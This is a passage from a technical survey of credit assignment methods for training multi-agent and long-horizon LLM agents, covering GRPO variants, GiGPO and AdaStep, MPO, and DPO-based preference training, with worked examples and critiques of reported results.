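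| | As reward (reward-to-go) | As advantage | As weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response (credit 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second response (credit −0.1) | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.15 |
| Third response (credit 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

With credits as rewards, the first response's reward-to-go is the whole score, as it would be under a shared reward. The second response has a positive reward-to-go despite its negative credit, because its reward-to-go includes the third response's reward.

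When credits are used as advantages, only a response's own credit affects its update. This works well for credits that already compare a response with its alternatives, such as C3's credits or changes in a critic's prediction. It works less well for Shapley shares, which include what an ordinary response would have earned. Using them as advantages makes most responses in a successful run more likely, whether or not they were good.

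When credits are used as weights, the run's advantage sets the direction of the update and the weights set its size. A negative weight causes a problem when the advantage is also negative, because their product is positive and the update makes the step more likely. *MemCalib* (Cao, Zhao et al., 2026) avoids this by using only non-negative weights. It trains models to give each remembered fact the right amount of influence on an answer, and finds the tokens a fact affected by removing the fact and recomputing each token's probability. Suppose a response has three tokens, each with an advantage of −0.6, and the credit is split equally between two of them. If half of the total advantage is spread evenly over all three tokens and the other half is divided between those two, the tokens get −0.75, −0.75 and −0.3, which still average −0.6.

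A mask is a weight of 0 or 1. CARL, a method that Zhang describes, trains only on the actions where the model was most uncertain. It matched full training with 72% fewer gradient updates on the tasks tested.

PPO usually works somewhere between the reward and advantage columns. It uses generalized advantage estimation, which adds later changes in the critic's prediction with shrinking weights:

$$A_t \;=\; c_t + \lambda A_{t+1}$$

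Here c_t is the change in prediction after response t, and λ lies between 0 and 1. The advantage is the response's own change when λ = 0 and the sum of all the changes from that response on when λ = 1. The table shows the advantages for the delivery run in which the Database agent wrote a faulty query and then corrected it.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
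| Faulty query | −0.40 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Corrected query | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Answer | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At λ = 0.8, the later correction already cancels the penalty for the faulty query. With an accurate critic, faulty queries still receive a penalty on average over many runs, because some go uncorrected. A low λ then gives the same expected update with less noise. With a poor critic, a higher λ is safer because it relies more on the true score.

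### Credit assigned after the fact

If the credits add up to the score R, the reward-to-go of response t is

$$G_t \;=\; R - \sum_{k<t} c_k$$

Dividing the score therefore changes a response's update only by subtracting the credits of earlier responses. If those credits depend only on what happened before response t, they act as a baseline, and the expected update is the same as under a shared reward. Changes in a critic's prediction meet this condition, as do RUDDER's rewards, because RUDDER applies its correction only at the end.

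Reward-to-go assumes that a step's reward doesn't depend on later actions, and a judge that reads the finished run doesn't meet this condition. Suppose a run has a plan and a query, the query alone decides success, and the judge gives the whole score to the plan. The plan then gets 1 in a successful run and 0 in a failed one, so the credits add up to the score in every run. But the query always gets 0, so its reward-to-go is always 0 and the model learns nothing about writing queries. The plan's credit depends only on the query that followed it, so it adds only noise to the training of plans.

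Return equivalence still holds, so the best policy under these rewards is also the best policy for the task. The update can't find that policy, because reward-to-go drops earlier rewards on the assumption that a later response can't affect them. If the judge instead gives the plan 1.2 and the query −0.2 in successful runs, a good query gets a lower reward than a bad one, so training makes good queries rarer.

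The label rule of Yang and colleagues can produce this reversal. Suppose an agent gives eight responses labelled +1 and two labelled neutral, and the last response is neutral. Each neutral response has a weight of −0.3. If a better last response raises the agent's credit from 0.6 to 0.9 but the judge still labels it neutral, its own credit falls from −0.18 to −0.27. The nine earlier responses together gain 0.39, which is more than the 0.3 increase in the agent's credit.

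A trainer can prevent the problem by computing each credit only from the record up to the next response. Keeping the task score as a separate signal also helps. In the example with the plan and the query, the query would then get a positive advantage in successful runs and a negative one in failed runs.

### What centring and dividing do

Many trainers centre the credits by subtracting their average, then divide by their standard deviation. The table shows the result of doing this within a single run.

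| | Credits | After centring | After dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear differences | 0.5, −0.1, 0.6 | 0.17, −0.43, 0.27 | 0.54, −1.40, 0.86 |
| Almost equal | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.007, −0.003, −0.003 | 1.41, −0.71, −0.71 |

Both runs scored 1.0, but after centring every row sums to zero, so conservation no longer holds. A run that scored 0 with the same gaps between its credits would produce the same update. Centring also turns two of the second run's positive credits negative. Division then enlarges a difference of 0.01, which may be only a judge's rounding, until it matters as much as the real differences in the first run.

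Centring the step rewards over all the runs of a task keeps the difference between good and bad runs. The rewards still sum to zero over the group of runs, but a successful run can have a positive total and a failed one a negative total.

When a trainer combines a task score with a step reward, the order of adding and normalising affects how much each one counts. Suppose the task score has a standard deviation of 0.5 across the group and the step reward has one of 0.05. If the trainer adds them and then normalises the sum, the step reward has little effect. Normalising each one before adding gives the step reward as much influence as the task score, even though it barely varied. Cao and colleagues normalise the rewards separately because their combined reward reduced one kind of memory error while increasing another.

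### Shared rewards and separate baselines

MAGRPO extends GRPO to teams of agents. As *MAS-OPD* (2026) describes it, the trainer samples several joint runs of a task and computes the reward-to-go at each turn, which is the sum of the rewards from that turn onward. It then subtracts the group's average for that turn and gives the result to every agent. Suppose one run earns rewards of 0.2 and then 0.6, and another earns 0.5 at both turns. The rewards-to-go are 0.8 and 0.6 for the first run, and 1.0 and 0.5 for the second. After subtracting the averages, the first run gets −0.1 at the first turn and +0.05 at the second, so training makes its second-turn actions more likely even though the run was worse overall. If the only reward is a final score, every agent gets the same credit at every turn, as it would with a shared reward.

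Turns with the same number may also follow very different conversations. *MAS-OPD* raises this objection to using ordinary GRPO for teams of agents, since an agent's second turn may score better only because another agent left it an easier task.

M-GRPO trains a main agent with several sub-agents. According to Zhang, it computes one advantage to measure each agent's contribution, by comparing outcomes across different teams, and another by comparing runs of the same agent. The trainer can then update the agents separately.

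Plain shared rewards are still used as a baseline. *DecArena* (2026), a benchmark for large decentralised teams, trains its GRPO baseline with eight runs per task. It averages over the tokens in each decision, so a long message doesn't count for more than a short one.

#### Dr. MAS

Agents that share a reward can still need different baselines, because some act only in certain runs. Suppose a team succeeds in seven of eight runs, and the Planner calls a Checker in only two of them, one successful and one failed. The group's mean reward is 0.875 and its standard deviation is 0.331, so GRPO gives the Checker an advantage of +0.38 in the successful run and −2.65 in the failed one. The Checker's average advantage is strongly negative, mostly because the Planner calls it when something already looks wrong.

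Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, show that such mismatches enlarge an agent's updates by a factor of roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the whole group, and μ_k and σ_k are those for the responses of agent k. The factor is an average of squared advantages, and for the Checker it is 3.6. Dr. MAS normalises each agent's scores with that agent's own mean and standard deviation. This brings the factor to 1 and gives the Checker +1 and −1.

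When scores are pass-or-fail and the success rate is exactly one half, the factor is already 1 for every agent, so the correction matters most on tasks that the team nearly always passes or nearly always fails. One drawback of the correction is that an agent that acts in only one run of the group gets an advantage of zero, because the group has no other run by that agent to compare with.

Feng and colleagues tested a solver and a verifier on mathematics, and a three-agent team on questions that need web-style searches. The table shows accuracy averaged over several benchmarks and 16 attempts per question.

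| Task and model | Weights | GRPO | Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4B | Shared | 56.8% | 59.0% |
| Mathematics, 4B | Separate | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Mathematics, 8B | Shared | 57.8% | 62.3% |
| Mathematics, 8B | Separate | 58.1% | 60.7% |
| Search, 3B | Shared | 34.8% | 36.7% |
| Search, 3B | Separate | 34.5% | 36.9% |
| Search, 7B | Shared | 41.5% | 42.5% |
| Search, 7B | Separate | 28.0% | 43.8% |

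The headline gains of 5.6% on mathematics and 15.2% on search are relative. In percentage points they average 3.2 and 5.3, and most of the search gain comes from the last row, where the GRPO team stopped calling its search agent. The other three search gains are between 1.0 and 2.4 points. Feng and colleagues ran their ablation in that same failing set-up. Using each agent's own mean raised accuracy from 28.0% to 39.1%, and using its own standard deviation raised it to 42.9%. Either change prevents the collapse, but the ablation gives little evidence about their effect on training that was already stable.

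Dr. MAS doesn't divide the score among steps, so all of one agent's responses in a run get the same advantage. Feng and colleagues list credit assignment across agents and turns as an unsolved source of instability.

### When the roles share one set of weights

In many teams, including SHARP's, one model plays every role and only the prompt differs. Agent-level credits then act as multipliers on different responses from the same model. Penalizing the Planner's plan also changes the weights used to write the queries, although the different prompts limit how much this affects them.

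An agent's credit can still conflict with the team's score when agents share weights. In the earlier example, the Database agent got more Shapley credit for returning a finished figure than for returning individual orders, although the team scored lower with the figure. A trainer that multiplies the Database response's gradient by the Database agent's credit favours the figure whether or not the Database agent and the Analyst share weights.

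Treating the run as the work of one learner fixes this case, because the Database response then also receives the Analyst's later credit. Its total is 1.0 with the orders and 0.7 with the figure. These totals equal the team's score, so dividing the score has no benefit for the agent that responds first.

When roles share weights, those that write more responses can also have more influence on the update. If the Planner writes one response per run and the Database agent writes eight, an average over all responses gives the Planner a ninth of the update. Dr. MAS averages over each agent's own responses instead. Neither shared nor separate weights did consistently better in the table. With Dr. MAS, separate weights did better on mathematics with the 4-billion-parameter model but worse with the 8-billion-parameter one.

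### Comparing responses made in the same state

GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimization) addresses the problem that the same turn number can mean a different situation in each run. It looks for states that occur more than once across a task's runs, such as the same product page in an online shop, and compares what the agent did next. The advantage of a response is

$$A \;=\; A_{\text{run}} + \omega\, A_{\text{state}}$$

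A_run is the ordinary GRPO advantage. A_state is the discounted score from that state on, minus the average over all visits to the state. ω is the weight on A_state. Trainers often also divide A_state by its standard deviation.

Suppose four runs reach the same closed fridge. In two of them the agent opens it and succeeds 5 and 10 steps later, and in the other two it walks away and fails. With a discount of 0.95 per step, the returns are 0.77, 0.60, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.34. Subtracting the average from each return gives +0.43 and +0.26 for opening the fridge, and −0.34 both times for walking away. GiGPO needs no critic, judge or extra runs.

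The method depends on states repeating exactly. States often repeat in simulated homes and shops, but a coding agent that has edited several files may never be in the same state twice. A state that occurs only once adds nothing to the run's advantage. Matching states by the current page also ignores the rest of the history, so the agent may have learned different things before each visit.

#### AdaStep

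The comparison also depends on what happens after the shared state. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two shopping runs in which the agent correctly clicks on "three meat" on the same page. One run finishes in 8 steps, while in the other the agent gets off track and finishes in 23. GiGPO gives the click 3.33 in the short run and −1.51 in the long one.

In their other example, the task is to cool a pot and put it on a stove. In four runs the agent washes the pot, which doesn't cool it, and one of those runs succeeds anyway. GiGPO gives washing +4.13 in that run and −0.74 in each of the others. The four values add up to +1.91, so training makes the useless step more likely.

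AdaStep multiplies A_state by a separate weight for each state:

$$w(s) \;=\; \frac{\text{variance between actions}}{\text{variance between actions} + \text{variance within actions}}$$

The variance between actions is the variance of the actions' average returns. The variance within actions measures how much returns differ after the same action. In the fridge example, nearly all the variation in returns is between opening the fridge and walking away, so the weight is 0.97. If each action had led to one success and one failure, with the same four returns, the weight would be 0.02.

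With AdaStep, the two correct clicks get 1.07 and 0.35. Washing the pot gets 0.86 once and −0.56 three times, for a total of −0.82, so training now discourages it.

Estimating the weight requires at least two different actions in the same state and at least two returns for each action. When a state has too few of either, AdaStep uses a weight of 1, as in plain GiGPO. Changing this default to 0 lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld from 97.6% to 92.2%, about the same as GiGPO's.

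| Success rate | GRPO | GiGPO | AdaStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.7B | 71.1% | 71.1% | 73.7% |
| ALFWorld, 4B | 77.6% | 88.0% | 93.0% |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 80.5% | 92.7% | 97.7% |
| WebShop, 1.7B | 38.8% | 64.6% | 65.2% |
| WebShop, 4B | 70.4% | 78.3% | 80.3% |
| WebShop, 7B | 66.1% | 77.6% | 82.4% |

These are averages over three random seeds, and the ALFWorld figures are for familiar kinds of room. In five of the six rows, comparing responses in the same state improved on GRPO by 8 to 26 points, and AdaStep's weighting added another 0.7 to 5 points. On ScienceWorld, AdaStep's lead over GiGPO was 9.4 points with the smallest model, but only 2.0 and 0.5 with the others.

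Wang and colleagues also trained with and without dividing by the standard deviation. On WebShop, leaving out the division raised success by 1.0 to 2.5 points in all four comparisons. On ALFWorld, it lowered AdaStep's success by 1.3 and 1.7 points and hardly affected GiGPO's. AdaStep outperformed GiGPO with or without the division.

### Treating a whole turn as one action

An agent acts on its environment one response at a time, but PPO normally computes an advantage for every token, which makes λ awkward to set. With λ = 0.95 per token and 300 tokens per response, a change in prediction one response later is weighted by less than a millionth. If λ is applied per response instead, and set to 0.8, a change five responses later is still weighted by about a third.

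Turn-PPO treats each complete response, together with the environment's reply, as one step and computes an advantage for each step. According to Zhang, it trained more stably than ordinary PPO and had better final results on WebShop and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

Turn-PPO also changes how PPO limits its updates. Trainers often make several updates from one batch of runs, so the model drifts from the version that generated them. PPO therefore multiplies each advantage by a ratio, the new probability of the text divided by its old probability, and stops rewarding changes that take the ratio too far from 1. If each of 100 tokens becomes 1% more likely, every token's ratio is 1.01, well within a typical limit of 20%, but the whole response becomes 2.7 times as likely. Turn-PPO computes one ratio for the complete turn, so the limit applies to this larger change.

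#### Multiscale Policy Optimization

*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives some evidence for treating turns as units. In 2,048 runs of a search agent, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in the critic's predictions within a run. Its method, MPO, works in three stages:

1. It computes one advantage per turn from the critic's predictions at the turn boundaries, with λ = 0.8.
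2. It adjusts the advantage of each token using changes in prediction within the turn, and keeps the turn's average fixed. If the turn's advantage is 0.3 and the local values for three tokens are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, the tokens get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.
3. It limits the update with the ratio for the complete turn, while each token keeps its own advantage.

The trainer then normalises all the token advantages in the batch, so the turn averages hold only up to that point.

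The table shows success on the first attempt with a 4-billion-parameter model. BrowseComp-Plus and GAIA test search and research, and Automation Bench tests automated workflows. SAO is the strongest of the earlier critic-based methods on these three benchmarks.

| | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | Automation Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.3% | 33.9% | 4.3% |
| PPO | 40.9% | 31.7% | 11.7% |
| SAO | 43.8% | 35.6% | 12.1% |
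| MPO without token adjustments | 41.8% | 34.2% | not tested |
| MPO with token ratios | 45.7% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| MPO | 48.1% | 39.5% | 13.3% |

On BrowseComp-Plus, MPO beat PPO by 7.2 points, but without the token adjustments it led by only 0.9 and did worse than SAO. Most of the improvement therefore came from distinguishing between tokens within a turn rather than from moving to turns, which is somewhat at odds with the paper's starting observation that predictions change mainly between turns. With a 30-billion-parameter model, MPO beat the best other method by 3.6 points on BrowseComp-Plus and 0.8 on Automation Bench.

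Each setting was trained once, and the reported results come from the best checkpoint. Small changes to λ changed the BrowseComp-Plus score by up to 1.8 points, and with one run per setting it is unclear how much of that is chance.

The low GRPO score on Automation Bench fits a pattern that *History Matters* (2026) summarizes from earlier work on teams of agents. Group comparisons did well on short tasks with frequent rewards, while a critic with access to all the agents' information did better on long tasks or tasks with rare rewards. The pattern isn't universal, since the same 4-billion-parameter model scored higher with GRPO (8.5%) than with PPO (7.2%) on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions.

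### Keeping the outcome reward and matching computation

Most of these methods (SHARP, FAULT, IGPO, AttnSR, T2SPO, GiGPO and AdaStep) train on the outcome reward alongside their finer credits or penalties. RUDDER and SPA-RL replace it with step rewards, and the framework of Yang and colleagues would do the same for successful runs. If a method keeps the outcome reward R and adds credits that sum to R, the total reward for every run is 2R, which doesn't change the best policy.

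Mixed rewards are also common in the wider literature. Zhang's survey of multi-agent training covers 84 works and classifies the reward design of 51. Of those 51, 15 combine several kinds of reward, ten use a shared reward, and only two fall mainly under process rewards.

Step-level methods often use more computation than the baselines they beat. Of 42 papers audited in Zhang's survey of credit assignment, 40 compared their method with training on whole-run credit, but only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget between the two. Half quantified the additional computation.

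The comparison between AdaStep and GiGPO is among the most closely matched in computation. AdaStep needs no additional runs or model calls, and on WebShop it increased the time for computing credits from 0.497 to 0.502 seconds per iteration. Dr. MAS likewise changes only the normalisation. MPO had the same number of training steps as the methods it was compared with, but it trains one critic, as PPO does, while GRPO trains none, so equal steps don't mean equal computation in the comparison with GRPO. Counterfactual Rollout Replay compared methods at equal GPU time.

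Zhang found no systematic study of whether a fixed budget is better used for many runs with a shared reward or for fewer runs with finer credit. Zhang conjectures that finer credit becomes the better choice as runs get longer.

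## Training with preference pairs

Preference training needs only a ranking of two responses to the same history, while policy-gradient training needs a number for every response. In the C3 example, four queries written from the same plan led to average scores of 0.85, 0.85, 0.4 and 0.1, so a trainer can pair the first query with the fourth and mark the first as better. Credits within a single run don't provide such pairs. For example, a plan with a credit of 0.5 and a query with a credit of −0.1 respond to different histories, so the trainer has to find a second response to one of those histories.

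Some methods instead pair a whole successful run with a whole failed run of the same task. If both runs start with the same plan, the plan cancels out, but the comparison still includes every response after the runs diverge. As with a shared reward, training then penalises good responses in the failed run. For this reason, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training a web agent, recommends pairing single actions. An automatic checker passes or fails every action, and the trainer pairs a passing action with a failing one from another attempt that reached the same page.

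### The DPO loss for one response

For a history h with a better response y⁺ and a worse response y⁻, the DPO loss is

$$L \;=\; -\log \sigma\Bigl(\beta\Bigl[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid h)} \;-\; \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid h)}\Bigr]\Bigr)$$

Here π_θ is the model being trained and π_ref is a frozen copy from before training. Each logarithm measures how much more or less likely a response has become, and the difference in square brackets is the margin. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the scaled margin into a probability that y⁺ is the better response. This follows the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards.

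Suppose the reference model writes the correct query with probability 0.2 and the faulty one with probability 0.4, and β is 0.5. (Real responses have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.) The table shows two models that training might produce.

| | Correct query | Faulty query | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.69 |
| First outcome | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.46 |
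| Second outcome | 0.1 | 0.067 | 1.10 | 0.46 |

In both outcomes, the odds of the correct query against the faulty one have tripled. With β = 0.1, those odds would have to rise 243-fold to reach the same loss, so a small β lets the model move much further from the reference. Each update is scaled by β(1 − σ(β × margin)), which *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) derives from the loss. This factor falls from 0.25 to 0.18 in the example, so pairs the model already separates well have less influence.

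The second outcome has the same loss as the first, although the correct query is half as likely as before. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be worse than both. This happens in practice, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites many earlier papers that observed DPO pushing both probabilities towards zero.

### Where the better response comes from

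Yang and colleagues suggest that the better response can come from an edit, a similar successful run, or a person or model. It can also come from new samples of the agent itself. The source affects what the agent learns from the pair.

A corrective edit changes only the mistake, such as a wrong name for the date column. *DCRM* (2025) hypothesises that training works best when two responses differ a lot in quality and little in anything else, which favours small edits. But lowering the probability of one response can also lower that of a very similar one. According to *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), how similarly the model represents the two responses internally predicts this problem, while the number of edited words generally doesn't. Edits can also produce text unlike the model's own. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) paired edited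 runs with the originals. Most kinds of edit made the trained agent more efficient to run, but one kind made training diverge.

*EvoCUA* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, compares a failed run with a successful one, finds the step where they diverge, and takes the preferred action from the successful run at that step. The two histories may still differ in ways that matter. If the successful Database agent had already looked up the column names and the failed one hadn't, training on the pair teaches the agent to guess a name it hasn't seen.

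Resampling avoids this mismatch because every alternative follows the same history. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) continues a run once with a particular skill and once without it, then ranks the continuations by success and efficiency. But an agent that never filters on the order date won't produce the correct query, no matter how often the trainer samples it. The ranking also depends on luck in the continuations.

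A stronger model or a person can supply responses that the agent would never write. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) pairs an expert's recorded action with a different action that the agent is likely to take in the same situation. It removes actions equivalent to the expert's, but it can still label another valid choice, such as checking the column names first, as the worse response. The histories also come from the expert's runs, so the agent gets little practice in the situations its own mistakes create. If the expert wrote all the better responses, the agent may also learn to copy the expert's style rather than its decisions.

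The agent can also repair its own failures, but *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) found that many such repairs were unsafe, invalid or incomplete, so its method scores each repair with a separate verifier before using it.

### Checking that a fix changes the outcome

A response may look better and still not lead to a solved task. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps a preference pair only if the agent succeeds when it continues from the better response. The method starts from failed runs of an 8-billion-parameter agent. At each step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposes five alternatives and grades them, along with the original response, from 0 to 1. If the original scores low and an alternative scores high, the agent finishes the run from the alternative to test the pair.

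The trained agent answered 49.5% of 103 research questions from GAIA, up from about 36% before this training. The pairs covered only 16% of the steps in the runs. The method beat every other training method in the comparison by at least 5 points, or about five questions. One of the methods it beat used the same judge at every step but didn't check outcomes, which suggests that the check helps.

A single success is weak evidence, though. If the agent would finish the task 30% of the time whatever it did at that step, there would still be an 83% chance that at least one of five alternatives succeeded. To rule this out, the trainer should also continue the original response several times and compare the success rates. *REFLECT* also uses re-runs to revise its choice of faulty step. It applies a fix for the suspected error, replays the run, and checks whether the outcome changed.

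### CausalFlow

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) builds preference pairs from the failures of single agents on four benchmarks. For each step in a failed run, a language model proposes three small corrections, and the method recomputes the steps that follow. If at least one correction turns the failure into a success, the method treats the step as a cause of the failure and pairs the original step with the smallest successful correction.

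| Benchmark | Failures | Repaired | How the method checks the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 330 | 173 (52.4%) | Model predicts the outcome |
| MBPP (short programs) | 488 | 201 (41.2%) | Runs the code |
| SealQA Hard (web questions) | 146 | 32 (21.9%) | Model predicts the outcome |
| MedBrowseComp (medical browsing) | 335 | 149 (44.5%) | Model predicts the outcome |
| Total | 1,299 | 555 (42.7%) | |

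Only the 201 programming repairs were checked by execution, while a model judged the other 354 (64%). Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs by hand on each of the two browsing benchmarks. Excluding unclear cases, 20 of 22 were valid on SealQA Hard and 25 of 29 on MedBrowseComp. The programming figures are also inconsistent, since the 523 passes and 488 failures total 1,011, more than the 947 tasks listed.

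The model that writes the corrections sees the right answer but is told not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues removed the answer, the share of successful proposals fell from 62.6% to 41.4% on SealQA Hard and from 64.7% to 58.7% on MedBrowseComp, but didn't fall on the other two benchmarks. Some browsing corrections may therefore contain facts the agent had no way to know, and training on them would teach it to assert things it hasn't found.

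The experiment cost about $85 in model calls, or 15 cents per repair, not counting the ablations. Bonagiri and colleagues leave training a model on the pairs to future work, so the repair rate doesn't show that the pairs improve an agent.

### MALT

*MALT* (Motwani, Smith and colleagues, 2024) trains three copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to work as a team. A generator answers a question, a verifier criticises the answer and a refiner writes the final version. For each training question, the method samples three answers, three critiques of each answer and three refinements of each critique, which gives 27 complete runs.

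A refinement scores 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A critique's score is the average score of its three refinements, and the score of a generator's answer is the average score of its three critiques. An output that scores above 0.5 counts as good. The trainer then pairs good and bad outputs that follow the same history, such as two critiques of one answer.

The threshold discards information. A critique that leads to two correct refinements out of three ranks above one that leads to a single correct refinement, but it gets the same label as one that leads to three. Using only three samples also makes the labels noisy. If two equally good critiques each lead to a correct refinement half the time, their labels differ half the time, and the preference in the resulting pair is due to chance.

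All three models first learn to imitate the good outputs. The verifier and refiner then train on preference pairs with DPO, but the generator doesn't, because DPO didn't improve it. The table compares the trained team with an untrained one. With voting, the team answers three times and returns the most common answer.

| | MATH | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained single model | 49.5% | 74.5% | 84.25% |
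| Untrained team | 51.75% | 77.5% | 84.75% |
| MALT | 52.25% | 77.5% | 83.5% |
| Untrained team, voting | 53.5% | 79.0% | 87.0% |
| Team trained by imitation only, voting | 53.75% | 76.0% | 86.75% |
| MALT, voting | 57.25% | 81.5% | 90.5% |

Motwani and colleagues report relative gains of 7% to 16% for MALT with voting over an untrained single model without voting. Compared with an untrained team that also votes, the gains are 2.5 to 3.75 points. Without voting, training makes almost no difference. These figures are averages over four random subsets of the test questions, with standard deviations of about 1 to 5 points. The benefit on GSM8K was much larger with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, where MALT raised accuracy from 60.5% to 71.0% without voting.

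### SWEET-RL

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a critic that is given information hidden from the agent. In the main task, the agent writes a Python function for a simulated customer whose request leaves out important details. The agent has ten rounds to ask questions before submitting the code, and it succeeds only if the code passes ten hidden tests. During training, the critic receives the reference solution as well as the conversation, so it can judge whether a question addresses a missing detail.

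The critic learns from pairs of stored runs in which one run scored higher. It gives each response an advantage, and training pushes the total advantage of the better run above that of the worse one. The trainer then samples 16 responses at each turn of the stored conversations and ranks them with the critic. It pairs a random response from the top half with one from the bottom half and trains the agent on these pairs with DPO. This second stage needs no further conversation with the customer.

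| Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.4% |
| Imitating successful runs | 28.2% |
| DPO on whole runs | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the reference solution | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL, advantages not divided by response length | 3.6% |

Without the reference solution, SWEET-RL did worse than plain whole-run DPO, so the single-turn pairs helped only when the critic was good enough. Without the division by length, the agent's responses got shorter until it almost always failed. SWEET-RL also did worse than whole-run DPO when only 3,000 stored runs were available, because the critic also needs training data.

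### Step rewards from preferences between runs

iStar, the method of Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, turns preferences back into numbers. The trainer runs the current agent several times, pairs better and worse runs, and trains a second model on them with the DPO loss. The reward for response a_t to history h_t is then

$$r_t \;=\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

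where π_φ is the second model and π_old is the agent's previous version, which also serves as the DPO reference. If the second model gives the correct query a probability of 0.4 and the old agent gave it 0.2, the reward with β = 0.5 is 0.35. If the faulty query's probability fell from 0.4 to 0.2, its reward is −0.35.

This works because the log-probability of a run is the sum of the log-probabilities of its responses. The DPO loss for two runs therefore depends only on the difference between their total step rewards, so training needs no step labels. As with SPA-RL's progress estimator, the data constrain only the totals, and how the model divides a total among the steps depends on what it generalises from other runs. The step rewards also don't add up to the task score. iStar normalises them across the group of runs, multiplies them by a weight and adds them to the ordinary advantage from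 the task score.

On WebShop, iStar succeeded in 86.5% of tasks and GiGPO in 84.1%. RLOO, which is the same algorithm as iStar with only the task score, succeeded in 77.4%. On VisualSokoban, iStar reached 91.7%, RLOO 86.3% and GiGPO 85.9%. These are averages over three seeds, and the 2.4-point lead over GiGPO on WebShop is smaller than the variation between seeds. Adding the step rewards directly to the task score, rather than normalising the two separately, lowered WebShop success from 89.1% to 81.3% in a test with one seed.

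In Liu and colleagues' social conversations, scores also rose, from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16 on a ten-point scale. These are relative gains of 1.8% and 7.2%, though Liu and colleagues report them as 14% and 48%.

### What pairs lose and gain

A pair records which response is better, but not by how much. Two queries that score 0.85 and 0.1 produce the same training signal as two that score 0.85 and 0.8. If the better response is always preferred, no finite margin minimises the loss, so the margin keeps growing until the updates become negligible or training ends.

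Preference pairs omit how much better one response is than the other, which can change the behaviour the agent learns. Suppose half of the customers want delivery times in working days and half in calendar days. Asking which they want scores 0.9 because the question uses up a turn. Guessing scores 1 or 0, for an average of 0.5. If a critic that is given each customer's choice ranks the responses, asking beats the guess "working days" for half of the customers and loses to it for the other half. DPO then gives asking no advantage, while a policy gradient that uses the scores gives it an advantage of 0.4. SWEET-RL's critic could have this problem because it is given hidden information, although that information clearly helped overall.

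Preference pairs also don't have to add up to the task score, so a failed run that yields five pairs contributes five times as many training examples as one that yields a single pair, even if both scored 0.

Training with preference pairs can use stored runs, including those from another model. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts DPO, which can learn from responses generated in advance, with GRPO, which needs fresh ones from the current model. Zhou and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on runs from an 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model's success rate fell from 35.0% to 31.9% when it imitated the smaller model's successful runs, but rose to 41.8% with DPO on whole runs and to 45.6% with SWEET-RL. Using stored runs saves less if the trainer checks each fix by re-running it, because that requires a live environment.

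Stored pairs also go out of date as the agent changes. In *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (2026), training on 1,905 pairs stopped a small model from repeating its guesses in the word game Wordle, but the model then began to produce invalid words and duplicated answer fields. The next round of pairs had to target these new errors, and a later round came from the current model's own games.

Training on a small set of preference pairs can badly damage an agent's performance. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-service agent on verified repairs of its first errors. With preference optimisation, the agent learned to hand every customer straight to a human and passed only 15.1% of simulated cases. An agent trained on the same repairs with another method passed 94.1%. In that method, the agent writes its own response, and a copy of the model that has seen the diagnosis and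 the repair guides its choice of each token. Performance also collapsed when the agent was trained simply to imitate the repairs, so the small dataset was probably part of the problem.

### Alternating rewards and preferences

Yang and colleagues propose a training loop that alternates policy-gradient updates on successful runs with preference updates on failed ones. They don't specify how often to switch, how to weight the two updates or when to refresh DPO's reference model.

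The two updates are not on a common scale. With β = 0.1, a new pair gives each of its responses a weight of 0.05, while a response with a credit of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5 if the trainer uses the credit as its advantage. The balance also shifts during training as the agent improves. For example, if its success rate rises from 20% to 90%, the ratio of failures to successes falls from 4:1 to 1:9.

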